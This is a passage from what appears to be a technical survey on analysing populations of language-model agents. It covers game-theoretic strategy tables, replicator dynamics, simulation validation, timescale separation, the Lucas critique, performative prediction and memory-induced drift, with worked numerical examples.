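Researchers disagree about the last entry. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conversable Complexity* that groups of language models are unusually easy to interpret, because the agents communicate in ordinary language and researchers can ask them why they acted. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, think it is virtually impossible to understand why a model gives a particular output, and doubt that such agents can reveal simple mechanisms.

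Readable messages help an analyst trace who told what to whom, but they also make it easy to believe a wrong explanation. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid around a bar. The agents began to use hashtags such as "#positivity", and fewer of them left the bar afterwards. The researchers concluded that the hashtags were critical in keeping agents there. But in their data, the exit rate started to fall several steps before the first hashtag appeared.

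### Reducing agents to strategies

An analyst can sometimes avoid simulating every detail by sorting behaviour into a few strategies. In *empirical game-theoretic analysis*, the analyst simulates encounters between these strategies, records the average payoffs in a table and solves the game the table defines.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, give the example of AI assistants that share an online service, which slows down when too many of them use it heavily. Suppose simulations of pairs of assistants produced these (invented) average payoffs for the assistant named on the left:

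| | Other is restrained | Other is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 3 | 1 |
| Aggressive | 4 | 0 |

If everyone is restrained, an assistant gains by becoming aggressive, since it gets 4 instead of 3. If everyone is aggressive, it gains by becoming restrained. The population is in equilibrium when no assistant gains by switching. With a share $x$ of restrained assistants, a restrained one gets $3x + 1(1-x) = 1 + 2x$ on average and an aggressive one gets $4x$. The two averages are equal at $x = 0.5$, where everyone gets 2, although everyone would get 3 if all were restrained.

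The solution covers only the strategies in the table, and a strategy the analyst forgot could overturn it. Tables also become huge when many agents interact at once. With six strategies and groups of 64, there are more than 11 million possible groups.

*Evolutionary dynamics* add a process by which the population might reach an equilibrium, or fail to. Successful strategies spread because users copy them or companies sell more of them. The standard formula is the *replicator equation*:

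$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f).$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of agents using strategy $i$, $f_i$ is their average payoff, and $\bar f$ is the average payoff of the whole population. A strategy's share grows if its average payoff is higher than the population's.

Suppose 80 percent of the assistants are restrained. They earn 2.6 on average, the aggressive ones earn 3.2, and the population average is $0.8 \times 2.6 + 0.2 \times 3.2 = 2.72$. The restrained share therefore changes at a rate of $0.8 \times (2.6 - 2.72) = -0.096$. One step of length 1 lowers it to about 70 percent, and further steps bring it towards 50 percent. The equation leaves out chance, and it cannot introduce a strategy that nobody uses.

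### Strategies written as code

Willis and colleagues had three language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) write down their strategies in advance for three games in which self-interest conflicts with the good of the group. In the public goods game, each player may put one unit into a pot, which is doubled and shared equally. In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the players contribute. In the common pool game, players harvest a resource that collapses if they take too much. Each game had 20 rounds, and players learned only how many others had cooperated.

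The researchers prompted each model for either a collective or a selfish strategy, using four synonyms for each attitude. The model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a Python program. The researchers replaced programs that failed to run but kept those with poor logic. They collected 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game, 9,216 in all.

Anyone can read such a program before it runs. One example is the selfish public goods strategy closest to GPT-5.4 Mini's average, which defects in the first round, and defects for the rest of the game once fewer than half of the other players have cooperated two rounds in a row. An analyst can therefore work out without a simulation that a group in which everyone uses this program will never cooperate.

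For programs whose behaviour was less obvious, Willis and colleagues computed the response to all 5,461 histories of opponents' play in a four-player game of seven rounds. In the public goods game, Claude's collective strategies cooperated in 68 percent of these histories and its selfish ones in 8 percent. GPT's figures were similar, but Gemini's were 39 and 14 percent. Even so, Gemini did best in this game when the researchers mixed each model's collective and selfish strategies. Even all-selfish Gemini groups did fairly well, apparently because many of their members cooperated in the first round. Groups using Claude or GPT did much worse once the share of collective strategies fell to about 40 percent.

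The researchers also simulated 512 users who could copy one another's choice of model and attitude. In each generation, a user with payoff $\pi_i$ met a random other with payoff $\pi_j$ and copied that user's choice with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\pi_j-\pi_i)}}.$$

Payoffs ran from 0 to 1, so the probability was 50 percent for equal payoffs and 73 percent for the largest possible gap. When differences are small and the population is large, this works like a slow version of the replicator equation. Occasional random changes let abandoned choices return.

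A hundred runs of 2,000 generations take at least 8 billion decisions for each game and group size. The strategies were programs, so one server could compute all these decisions. The table shows the average results over the last 100 generations. Welfare is measured on a scale from 0 percent, the worst total payoff the game allows, to 100 percent, the best.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
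|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some of them happen to consist entirely of collective agents, who prosper and get copied. But agents in larger groups also gain less from contributing. In the public goods game, a player who contributes one unit gets half of it back in a group of four and only about 3 percent of it in a group of 64. Making the pot grow in proportion to group size would keep this return constant and show how much of the collapse remains.

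The approach is also less realistic. Agents could only cooperate or defect, could not talk, and could not rewrite their strategies during a game. A model that chooses its move each round may also play differently from the strategy it would have written in advance.

### Changing one part of the agent

Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Shachi*, kept the language models live and made the parts around them interchangeable. In their software, an agent consists of a language model, a configuration (such as its persona), a memory and a set of tools. It chooses an action according to

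$$A \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid O, S; C),$$

where $O$ is what it observes, including the available tools, $S$ is its memory and $C$ its configuration. A separate program takes everyone's actions and computes the next state of the environment. So $\pi$ is the response function, the environment program contains the interaction structure, and a researcher can replace either without rewriting the other.

In one experiment, simulated traders bought and sold a chemical stock and a technology stock around the US tariff announcements of April 2025. The researchers gave the traders more information in stages and ran each version five times. With no news, traders placed 0.99 buy orders for every sell order in the chemical stock. Adding a headline about the coming tariffs to their configuration cut this to 0.51. Adding a memory summarising research on how tariffs affect markets raised it to 0.62, and adding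 a tool that fetched daily news lowered it to 0.44. For the technology stock, the corresponding figures were 0.73, 0.45, 0.59 and 0.55.

This shows that the information changed the whole market's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the effects of memory or tools themselves, because each addition brought different information. The research summary might have had the same effect if the researchers had put it in the configuration. The additions were also cumulative, so the news tool's effect on traders without the summary is unknown.

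Another experiment let the same agents alternate between the stock market and a simulated social network where people were discussing Amazon's new physical shops. Agents then placed 6.1 percent more buy orders for the technology stock and 8.5 percent fewer sell orders. Its price rose more slowly than without the social network, although one would expect these changes to make it rise faster. The experiment had only three runs, so this could be partly luck. Still, it illustrates why an analyst who knows which way individual agents have shifted should simulate the market before predicting a price.

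### Fitting a simulation to real data

Simulated agents can also learn from records of real behaviour. *MF-LLM* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, about thousands of events such as rumours and policy debates. The simulation alternates between two language models. One writes a short running summary of how the population is reacting, and the other uses this summary and a user's profile to write that user's next post. The summary has the same role as the average in mean-field theory, so no agent has to read everyone else's posts. The simulation starts with real posts and then continues with posts it generates.

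The researchers trained the second model to reproduce real posts. They trained the first to write a summary $m$ that minimises

$$I(m;X) - \beta\, I(m;Y),$$

where $I$ measures shared information, $X$ is the history so far, $Y$ is the users' next actions and $\beta$ sets the balance. In other words, the summary should drop whatever doesn't help to predict what people do next.

They then compared the mix of moods, opinions and behaviour in the simulated and real populations using relative entropy, where a lower score means a closer match. With a small Qwen model, the complete method scored 0.51, compared with 0.97 for agents that saw only their profile and the topic.

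A version trained on individual posts without any summary predicted the next real post better, but its simulated populations were about 50 percent further from the real ones. This fits Itkin's warning that a model can be accurate about individuals without being accurate about groups. Larger models also did worse than the small one, because their agents gave very similar answers.

A forecast that began after 70 steps of real data predicted a rumour's prevalence as 0.645, compared with an actual 0.643. Forecasts that started earlier were less accurate, and small errors built up over long runs. Mi and colleagues also used the simulation to compare ways of stopping the rumour. Predicting the effects of these interventions is much harder, because a model can reproduce what people did and still be wrong about how they would have reacted to an intervention that never happened.

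### Right results for the wrong reasons

A simulation can match reality even though its agents work differently from the real ones. In older computer models of the El Farol bar, agents predicted attendance from previous weeks, and actual attendance fluctuated around 60 percent of the population. Takata and colleagues gave their agents no such forecasting rule and let them chat instead. Attendance settled slightly above 60 percent in all ten runs. Someone who knew only the attendance could not tell which kind of agent had produced it. Larooij and Törnberg write that agent-based models provide sufficient explanations but not necessary ones.

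The usual remedy is to match several patterns at once, which ecologists call *pattern-oriented modelling*. If a wrong model has a one in five chance of matching any single pattern, it has only a one in 125 chance of matching three unrelated ones. For example, the language-model agents gathered in a group before the bar filled up, and those who had been inside longest were the most likely to stay once it was crowded. Agents that only forecast attendance have no reason to do either. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) points out that such methods are difficult to apply to language models because their decision rules are hidden in their weights.

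The analyst should also reserve some data for testing and not use it to build the model. Kuroki and colleagues compared their tariff simulation with real share prices and found that both kinds of stock fell, with technology stocks falling less. But the news their agents read included reports that the Dow Jones index was plunging, so the general fall was partly an input. The only other evidence is that the simulation ranked the two stocks correctly, which would happen by chance half the time.

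Comparing a simulation with a *null model*, which leaves out the mechanism under study, shows how impressive a match is. In the Weibo study, the null model used agents that saw only their own profile and the topic, so they couldn't influence one another. Showing agents the most recent posts by others, as several well-known simulators do, made the match worse, as measured by relative entropy, with all four language models tested. Without the null model, one might easily have credited those simulators with capturing social influence.

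#### Schedules and prompts

Few researchers seem to have tested how update order affects language-model agents. The nearest evidence comes from *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), in which Ye, Cao and colleagues varied the probability that an agent becomes active in a given round of a simulated social network. In all four model families, this changed how strongly agents interacted with others of the same opinion. An earlier paper by the same team, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), had found no significant effect with GPT-5.2, so even conclusions about robustness can be fragile. Software that builds simulators automatically may make such problems harder to spot because, according to *ABSClaw* (2026), it mostly generates unconstrained code, whose scheduling is difficult to inspect.

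Prompt wording can have far larger effects. Ye and colleagues had two agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The persona in the prompt always described a strategic player who maximises its payoff. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2 percent of the time when the persona was written as a plain paragraph, and 23.0 percent when it was written as a descriptive bullet list.

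Against opponents with fixed strategies, the same change shifted cooperation by only 27 percentage points on average. Interaction also amplified the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and weakened it for DeepSeek V3.2. An average over a few fixed opponents is therefore a poor guide to how two live agents will play, because they keep reacting to each other. To predict their game from tests of single agents, an analyst would have to measure how each one responds to each history of play.

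The remedy is to rerun the simulation with several wordings, schedules and models. Ye and colleagues recommend sorting these changes by what they represent. If an echo chamber appears only on networks where like-minded people already follow each other, the finding applies only to such networks. If it appears only when personas are written as bullet lists, it is probably an artefact. With deployed AI agents, however, the prompt is part of the real system, so the analyst should vary the wording only as much as users' prompts will vary.

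### How well researchers have validated their simulations

Reviewers have mostly been critical. Larooij and Törnberg examined 35 studies that used interacting language models to simulate human behaviour. Fifteen relied solely on subjective checks, such as whether the behaviour seemed believable, and some of the studies asked another language model to judge this. None included a sensitivity analysis to find out which settings mattered, and most relied on a single run. Even studies that used real data often tested the wrong thing. For example, researchers studying how a platform's algorithm affects its users would check whether the simulated posts resembled human writing.

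More recent work reports similar problems. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) finds that much of the literature presents a few selected transcripts as evidence of realism, gives little information about variation between runs, and makes few comparisons with explicit baselines. The field is also growing quickly. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 already returned 4,200 results for that year.

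Another common complaint is that simulated people are too alike. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls this the "average persona" problem, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review in which most studies that measured variation found less of it than in human populations.

This last complaint matters less for predicting AI agents. If ten thousand households use the same model to buy coffee, a simulation in which their agents all behave alike may be accurate. But the simulated marketplace may still lack something that real agents respond to, such as a seller who changes product descriptions to attract them. Finding that out requires records of deployed agents.

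## Checking whether feedback is too fast to treat the levels apart

An analyst who uses a January measurement of a shopping agent to predict coffee prices in March assumes that the agent will still respond in much the same way. Predicting how ten thousand agents will respond to a particular best-seller list also requires assuming that the list stays roughly the same while they respond. Neither assumption is ever exactly true, and the resulting error depends largely on how fast the agents and the marketplace change relative to each other.

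### Parts that settle before the whole moves

The basic theory comes from Ando and Simon's *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961), which studies *nearly decomposable* systems. These are made up of groups whose members affect one another strongly, while the groups affect one another weakly.

Their example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Thick walls separate its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose two cubicles in one room start at 16 and 24 degrees, and two in the next room start at 10 and 14. A few hours later, the first room is at about 20 degrees throughout and the second is at about 12. Days later, the whole building is at 16.

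Over a few hours, you can calculate the temperatures in each room as if the other room didn't exist. Over days, one thermometer per room is enough, because the cubicles within a room are always at the same temperature. Ando and Simon showed that both simplifications work for any system of linear equations with the same pattern of strong and weak links. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) later related the accuracy of the approximation to the strength of the links between groups.

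Agents that adjust within minutes to a list that changes over months will settle before the list has moved much. The analyst can therefore calculate their settled behaviour for each possible list, then work out how the list changes. The self-consistency equation for agents who all see one another relies on this difference in speed, because it finds the group's settled behaviour while everything else stays fixed.

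Near-decomposability is a demanding condition, though. Economies roughly satisfy it, except that household consumption has strong links to most industries. A best-seller list that every agent reads is a similar exception, because it connects ten thousand households that would otherwise have little effect on one another.

### When agents and system move at similar speeds

A pair of equations shows how the approximation breaks down. Let $x$ be the agents' average behaviour, such as how far purchases of a coffee are above their usual level. Let $s$ be the state of the system, such as how far the coffee is above its usual place on the list. Suppose that

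$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + 0.8s, \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = e\,(0.8x - s).$$

Purchases and rank would each return to normal on their own, but each also raises the other. The unit of time is roughly how long the agents take to adjust, and $e$ is how fast the list adjusts relative to the agents. At $e = 0.01$, the list is a hundred times slower than the agents.

If the list is slow, purchases settle where $dx/dt = 0$, which means $x = 0.8s$. Putting this into the other equation gives

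$$\frac{ds}{dt} = e\,(0.64 - 1)\,s = -0.36\,e\,s,$$

so a disturbance should die away at rate $0.36e$. The true long-run rate is the smaller solution $r$ of $r^2 - (1+e)r + 0.36e = 0$.

| Speed of the list, $e$ | Predicted rate | True rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0036 | 0.00358 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.034 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 80% |

For small $e$, the relative error is about $e$ times the product of the two couplings, or $0.64e$. Weak coupling can therefore keep the error small even when feedback is fast. With couplings of 0.1 instead of 0.8, the prediction is 10 percent off at $e = 1$.

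At $e = 10$, the list changes ten times faster than the agents, and the approximation works again if we reverse the roles and let the list settle for each level of purchases. This predicts a rate of 0.36, and the true rate is 0.34. So the approximation has trouble when feedback is about as fast as the agents, but very fast feedback can be easy to handle.

The error can also be worse than a wrong rate. Let $s$ now be the coffee's price. Purchases push the price up with a coupling of +2, and a high price reduces purchases with a coupling of −2:

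$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x - 2s, \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = e\,(2x - s).$$

If we assume purchases settle first, $x = -2s$ and the price returns smoothly to normal at rate $5e$. But at $e = 1$ the price in the true system oscillates around its normal level, with each swing about a fifth as large as the one before. The approximation can't oscillate at any value of $e$, because the price is its only changing quantity and stops changing when it reaches its normal level. To avoid oscillation with these couplings, either the agents or the price would have to be at least about 18 times faster than the other.

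These swings die out, but in systems where both sides learn, they may not. In *AI-Farol*, Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026) give the El Farol bar a learning algorithm that sets its prices. When the bar is half empty, the algorithm cuts the price. The bar then gets crowded and people have a bad time, so fewer come the next week. The algorithm responds only to the fall in revenue and cuts the price again. Polenakis and colleagues argue that slow learning tends to lead to an approximate equilibrium, while fast learning on both sides can keep the cycle going indefinitely. They also attribute some of the instability in their simulations to a badly specified model of demand, so an analyst who sees prices swing should check the seller's forecasts before attributing the swings to mutual adaptation.

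Relative speed can even determine where a population ends up. In *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026), learning agents share a resource that their behaviour can deplete. In one setting, the agents and payoffs stayed the same while the resource's response time varied. At the three fastest response times, the resource ran out and cooperation stayed low. At the slowest, cooperation had time to grow before the resource was gone.

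*Simon on complexity* (2013) raises a more general objection to near-decomposability. When causes are non-linear, small differences can have large effects, which makes it doubtful that anyone can separate the influences of connected subsystems. The objection is strongest near a tipping point. There, the factor $1/(1-g)$ that magnifies errors in a predicted cascade also lengthens the time the population takes to settle, so agents that were comfortably faster than the platform may no longer be.

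The coffee example is still separable, even at $e = 1$. An analyst could measure how purchases respond to rank by testing agents, and how rank responds to purchases by testing the ranking algorithm, then solve the two equations together to get the exact answer. Only the shortcut of letting one side settle fails. The levels may stop being separable if the couplings don't stay at their measured values.

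### The same dispute in social theory

Sociologists have argued for decades about whether it is possible to study people's actions apart from the social structure in which they act. Archer (1995) thinks it is, because a structure exists before the actions that transform it, and the transformed structure comes after them. In *Morphogenetic Theory and the Constructivist Institutionalist Challenge*, Newman (2019) illustrates this with a politician who has to work within an existing political system even when trying to reform it. Any reform comes later and sets the conditions for the next politician.

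Researchers can therefore hold the structure constant while they examine what people do within it, then look at what those actions changed. *The Archers* (2005), a review of Margaret Archer's books, compares this to watching the process in slow motion.

Anthony Giddens held that structure and action constitute each other. A grammar, for instance, exists only because people follow it when they speak, and every sentence they speak helps sustain it. Margaret Archer called this view "central conflation" and objected that it leaves no way to study how structure and action affect each other.

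Robert Archer's *Structure, Agency and the Sociology of Education* (1999) supports this complaint with a case from a junior school. After local authority advisers inspected the school, its head and deputy had half an hour to read the report before the governors received it. They could correct facts but could not challenge the judgements. This rule was already in place when they sat down to read, and they could not change it during that half hour.

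Giddens has had defenders too. *For “Central Conflation”* (2014) accepts Archer's label and defends the position. Le Boutillier (2008), in *Dualism and duality*, argues that separating ideas from the people who hold them makes no sense. Colin Hay objected that Archer's scheme puts structure and agency in different periods, as if they were separate things. According to Newman, Archer holds that both are present at every stage, and that a structure comes before any particular group of people, though not before people in general.

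Archer's order of events holds even when change is rapid. If a best-seller list updates after every purchase, each purchase still responds to an existing list and affects only the next list. But her method also requires the structure to last, because learning how agents behave under a given list means observing many purchases before it changes. Here, each list lasts for only one purchase. The cycles also overlap, since each update results from one agent's purchase and is the starting condition for another's.

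An analyst can stop a software marketplace, hold the list constant and collect thousands of decisions under it, which isn't possible in a human society. This works for a ranking formula or a fee, which exists in a file even when no agent is shopping. It doesn't work for a convention that exists only in the agents' habits, because holding the convention constant would also hold the agents constant. Giddens's view seems right about structures of that kind.

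### When the system changes the agents

The couplings in the worked example stayed at 0.8 throughout. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, gave the classic argument that in an economy they wouldn't. Economists at the time fitted equations to past data, put in a new policy and read off the result. In Lucas's notation, they used

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \epsilon_t),$$

where $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ the policy, $\epsilon$ random shocks, and $\theta$ a set of fixed numbers describing behaviour. But people's behaviour depends on what they expect, and a new policy changes what they expect. Lucas therefore replaced $\theta$ with $\theta(\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ describes the rule by which policy is set. This argument is now known as the *Lucas critique*.

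One of Lucas's examples is a temporary income tax. Suppose a household takes home $5,000 a month and spends 90 percent of the income it expects in the long run, or $4,500. A permanent tax of $500 a month cuts its spending to $4,050, which is still 90 percent of its take-home pay. If the household knows the tax will last only one month, its expected long-run income barely changes, so it still spends nearly $4,500, almost all of that month's take-home pay. An economist who applied the old 90 percent to take-home pay would wrongly predict spending of $4,050.

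Shopping agents could cause the same mistake. Suppose they buy two bags of coffee instead of one during one-day discounts. An analyst might conclude that a permanent discount would double sales, but agents told that the discount is permanent have no reason to stock up.

Lucas also argued that behaviour does not always change slowly enough for old estimates to remain useful for a while, because some policies, such as the temporary tax, change it at once. A model that forecasts accurately may still be unfit for comparing policies. Forecasters can keep its short-term forecasts accurate by adjusting its numbers as behaviour drifts, without knowing what would happen under a different rule.

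Lucas thought that people's responses to a rule are predictable only if they know what the rule is. Analysts of AI agents have an advantage over economists because they can describe a proposed rule in the prompt and measure the response before anyone adopts it, though they have to repeat the measurement for each rule. In the simulated economy of *LLM Economist* (2025), agents' responsiveness to taxes shifted whenever the tax rates changed, so the best rate had to be computed again. *ADAGE* (2025) instead builds a practical version of $\theta(\lambda)$ by training simulated agents that take the current rules as an input, while an outer layer of the program adjusts those rules.

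### When retraining settles

Companies often respond to changing behaviour by retraining their models on new data, and the retrained models then change that behaviour again. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when this process settles. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data that results from its use would produce the same model.

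Their condition uses three quantities:

- $\varepsilon$, the *sensitivity*, is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The shift is the average distance by which one would have to move the data points to turn the old data into the new.
- $\beta$, the *smoothness*, limits how fast the slope of the loss (the measure of the model's error) can change as the data or the parameters change.
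- $\gamma$, the *strong convexity*, is the least curvature of the loss. When it is large, the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model.

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. Each round multiplies the distance from that model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, which *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) writes as $\rho$. Removing 99 percent of the distance takes at most seven rounds when $\rho = 0.5$ and at most 44 when $\rho = 0.9$.

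Suppose a marketplace publishes a forecast $\theta$ of a coffee's weekly sales, in thousands of bags. Agents like popular coffee, so they buy $1 + \varepsilon\theta$ thousand bags on average. If the loss is half the squared error, then $\beta = \gamma = 1$ and the limit for $\varepsilon$ is 1. Retraining simply sets the next forecast to the latest average sales:

$$\theta_{t+1} = 1 + \varepsilon\,\theta_t.$$

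With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a first forecast of zero, the next forecasts are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and they approach 2, where a forecast of 2,000 bags leads to sales of 2,000 bags. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$, they are 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and they keep growing until the warehouse is empty. A loss with $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ would lower the limit on $\varepsilon$ to 0.25, because the best forecast would then move further for the same change in the data.

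Sensitivity matters whether agents buy more or less when the forecast rises. If agents avoid popular coffee because they fear it will sell out, sales might average $4.4 - 1.2\theta$. Starting from 1, the next forecasts are 3.2, 0.56 and 3.73, alternating above and below 2 and moving further from it each time.

Above the limit, retraining may or may not settle. Sharp thresholds are especially troublesome. Perdomo and colleagues describe a case where the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half, and 0 otherwise. With retraining, the forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever, like attendance at the El Farol bar when all the agents move at once.

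The limit is looser if some of the data doesn't react to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if at least a share $\alpha$ of the data is unaffected, $\rho$ is multiplied by $1-\alpha$. If half the coffee buyers never look at the forecast, an $\varepsilon$ of 1.2 gives a $\rho$ of 0.6, and the process settles.

Settling does not guarantee a good result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which retraining reliably converges to the worst possible model when $\varepsilon$ is between $\gamma/2\beta$ and $\gamma/\beta$.

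The standard version of the theory also assumes that people finish reacting to each model before the next one arrives, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. Reacting may take hours for drivers following a navigation app, and years for loan applicants working out how a bank judges them. A "stateful" version drops this assumption by letting the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the model.

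The difference can decide whether the process settles. Suppose the agents that avoid popular coffee get only halfway to their new level of purchases before the next retraining. Starting from 1, the forecasts are then 2.1, 1.99, 2.001, so they settle near 2 instead of swinging widely. With agents that like popular coffee, the forecasts still diverge at $\varepsilon = 1.2$, but more slowly. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) proves a similar result for models that retrain in small steps. In its example of a self-reinforcing forecast, no step is small enough to make the process settle once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\gamma/\beta$.

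### Do language-model agents drift?

The weights of a deployed language model usually stay fixed between updates, so its response function strictly doesn't change if memory is counted as an input. But few analysts can measure how the model responds to every possible memory, so in practice an agent drifts when its memory leads it into situations that nobody has tested.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 shifted its stated beliefs by 54.7 percent after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4 shifted by 27.2 percent on political issues after reading texts from the opposing side. The models' choices of tools changed accordingly, so the effect was not limited to how they talked.

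Stored preferences can also affect decisions to which they are irrelevant. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user who was, for example, impatient or careful with money, then gave them tasks in which these traits should have made no difference. The memories degraded the tool settings the models chose at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. The researchers planted the memories, so the experiment shows how strongly memories can affect an agent but not how quickly they build up in use.

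Small deviations could plausibly build up. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent that keeps rewriting its summary of a user can turn a mild preference into a strong one. *Agent Drift* (2026) points to shared memory, through which agents' outputs return as their inputs. For instance, one needlessly long answer becomes a model for the next.

Evidence on mutual adaptation is more mixed. Li, Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, ran two copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, for 200 rounds. They sorted the outputs into three categories, one labelled D. Alone, each copy produced D about 4 percent of the time. When messages went only one way, the receiver's share of D rose to about 25 percent, while the sender's stayed low. When messages went both ways, both shares rose.

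Recorded messages had about the same effect as a live sender, so this is not clear evidence against separability. The receiver's share of D exceeded the sender's by 0.207 with a live sender and by 0.221 with recorded messages from a third copy. When the receiver was given more of its own history instead, the gap was only 0.029. The new behaviour was therefore a response to messages, and an analyst could have measured it by giving recorded messages to a single agent. That measurement would have to include the order of the messages, because asking the same five questions in reverse led to different answers. However, the live sender ignored all replies, so the comparison doesn't show what two-way adaptation adds.

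Some agents hardly adapt to their partners. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), pairs of agents described abstract shapes to each other, a task in which human pairs gradually develop their own shared names for the shapes. The agents' descriptions overlapped as much between agents that had never met as between partners, because the overlap came from their common training. An analyst therefore has to test whether the particular population drifts, rather than assume that it does or doesn't.

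### Four checks on a real population

The obvious start is a list of every loop through which agents' actions come back to affect them, with its duration. For the marketplace, it might look like this (the durations are invented):

| Loop | What changes | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Stock and rank after each purchase | Ten minutes |
| Memory | The notes each agent keeps | Two weeks |
| Retraining | The model that ranks the listings | One week |
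| Rule change | Fees and what agents can see | One year |

An analyst can estimate a duration by disturbing the quantity and timing how long about two thirds of the disturbance takes to disappear. If the outcome is the average price in March, the analyst can use settled values for stock and hold the fees fixed. Memory and retraining are hard to treat separately because their durations differ by a factor of only two. The worked example suggests that a factor of a hundred is safe and a factor of ten is tolerable, provided the couplings are no stronger than in that example. Trading programs like those involved in the 2010 Flash Crash can complete the action loop many times before a person reacts, so durations from human markets are a poor guide.

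Delays also belong on the list. Suppose a seller continuously corrects its price at a rate of half the gap to its target per day, but estimates that gap from old sales figures. The price settles if the figures are less than about three days old, but swings more and more widely if they are four days old. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies the same problem in populations that learn from late punishments.

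#### Measuring again after exposure

The next check is to take some agents out of the population after a few weeks and repeat the original measurements. Each trial should use a fresh copy of the agent with its memory intact, so that testing doesn't change the agent. With 200 trials on each occasion and a purchase probability near 0.7, a change smaller than about 9 percentage points could easily be chance. Lowering this threshold to 5 points takes about 650 trials on each occasion.

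The marketplace may not have caused a change in the agents, because agents can also drift from accumulating a lot of text of any kind. The analyst therefore needs a comparison group that has worked equally long without contact with other agents.

#### Replaying with frozen agents

Agents may drift without affecting the outcome. To check this, the analyst runs the same period twice from the same starting point, once with agents updating their memories as usual and once with every agent keeping the memory it started with. If the average price differs between the two by no more than it varies across repeated runs of the same setup, the drift doesn't affect that price, though it might affect the largest seller's share.

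An agent that receives a recording of other agents' actions can react to them without influencing them. The difference between this replay and a live run therefore measures how much the agent's effect on the others matters. The replay becomes less realistic the longer it runs, because after a while the recorded agents are responding to actions that the agent didn't take.

#### Slowing the loop

The most direct check is to slow the feedback and see what changes. For example, a marketplace could update its best-seller list once a day instead of once an hour. If the agents' behaviour settles between updates in both cases, the slower version should go through the same changes and reach the same result, only later.

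If it doesn't, the kind of difference points to the cause. Swings that disappear came from the speed of the loop, as they did with the agents that avoided popular coffee. Growth that continues at a slower pace comes from the strength of the coupling, and slowing the marketplace further won't stop it. The comparison can mislead, though, because a daily list also pools more purchases and so contains less noise. Updating the list hourly but ranking products by the last 24 hours of sales would help separate the effect of slower updates from the effect of lower noise.

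### Analysing agents and structure together

Designers can sometimes restore the separation when these checks fail. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) describes two-timescale learning, in which some agents learn much faster than others. Each agent's environment shifts as the other agents learn, but a fast learner has time to adapt if the others learn slowly. *TacoMAS* (2026) applies the idea to teams of language models by updating the agents' capabilities many times between changes to who communicates with whom.

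An analyst who can't slow anything down has to model the agents and the structure as one system. The model's state includes the agents' memories as well as the prices and rankings, and the model updates them together. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) proposes simulation software that works this way. After every step, the agents adapt to feedback from the environment, and the environment adapts to their combined behaviour.

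The simulation's time steps have to be as short as the shortest time in which both sides change noticeably. In the example with purchases and prices at $e = 1$, the true swings shrink, but a simulation that computes both changes from the current values and then advances a full unit of time doubles the disturbance at every step. With steps of 0.1, the simulated swings die out too. Much slower loops can still be held constant, so the analyst of the March price doesn't need to model changes in fees.

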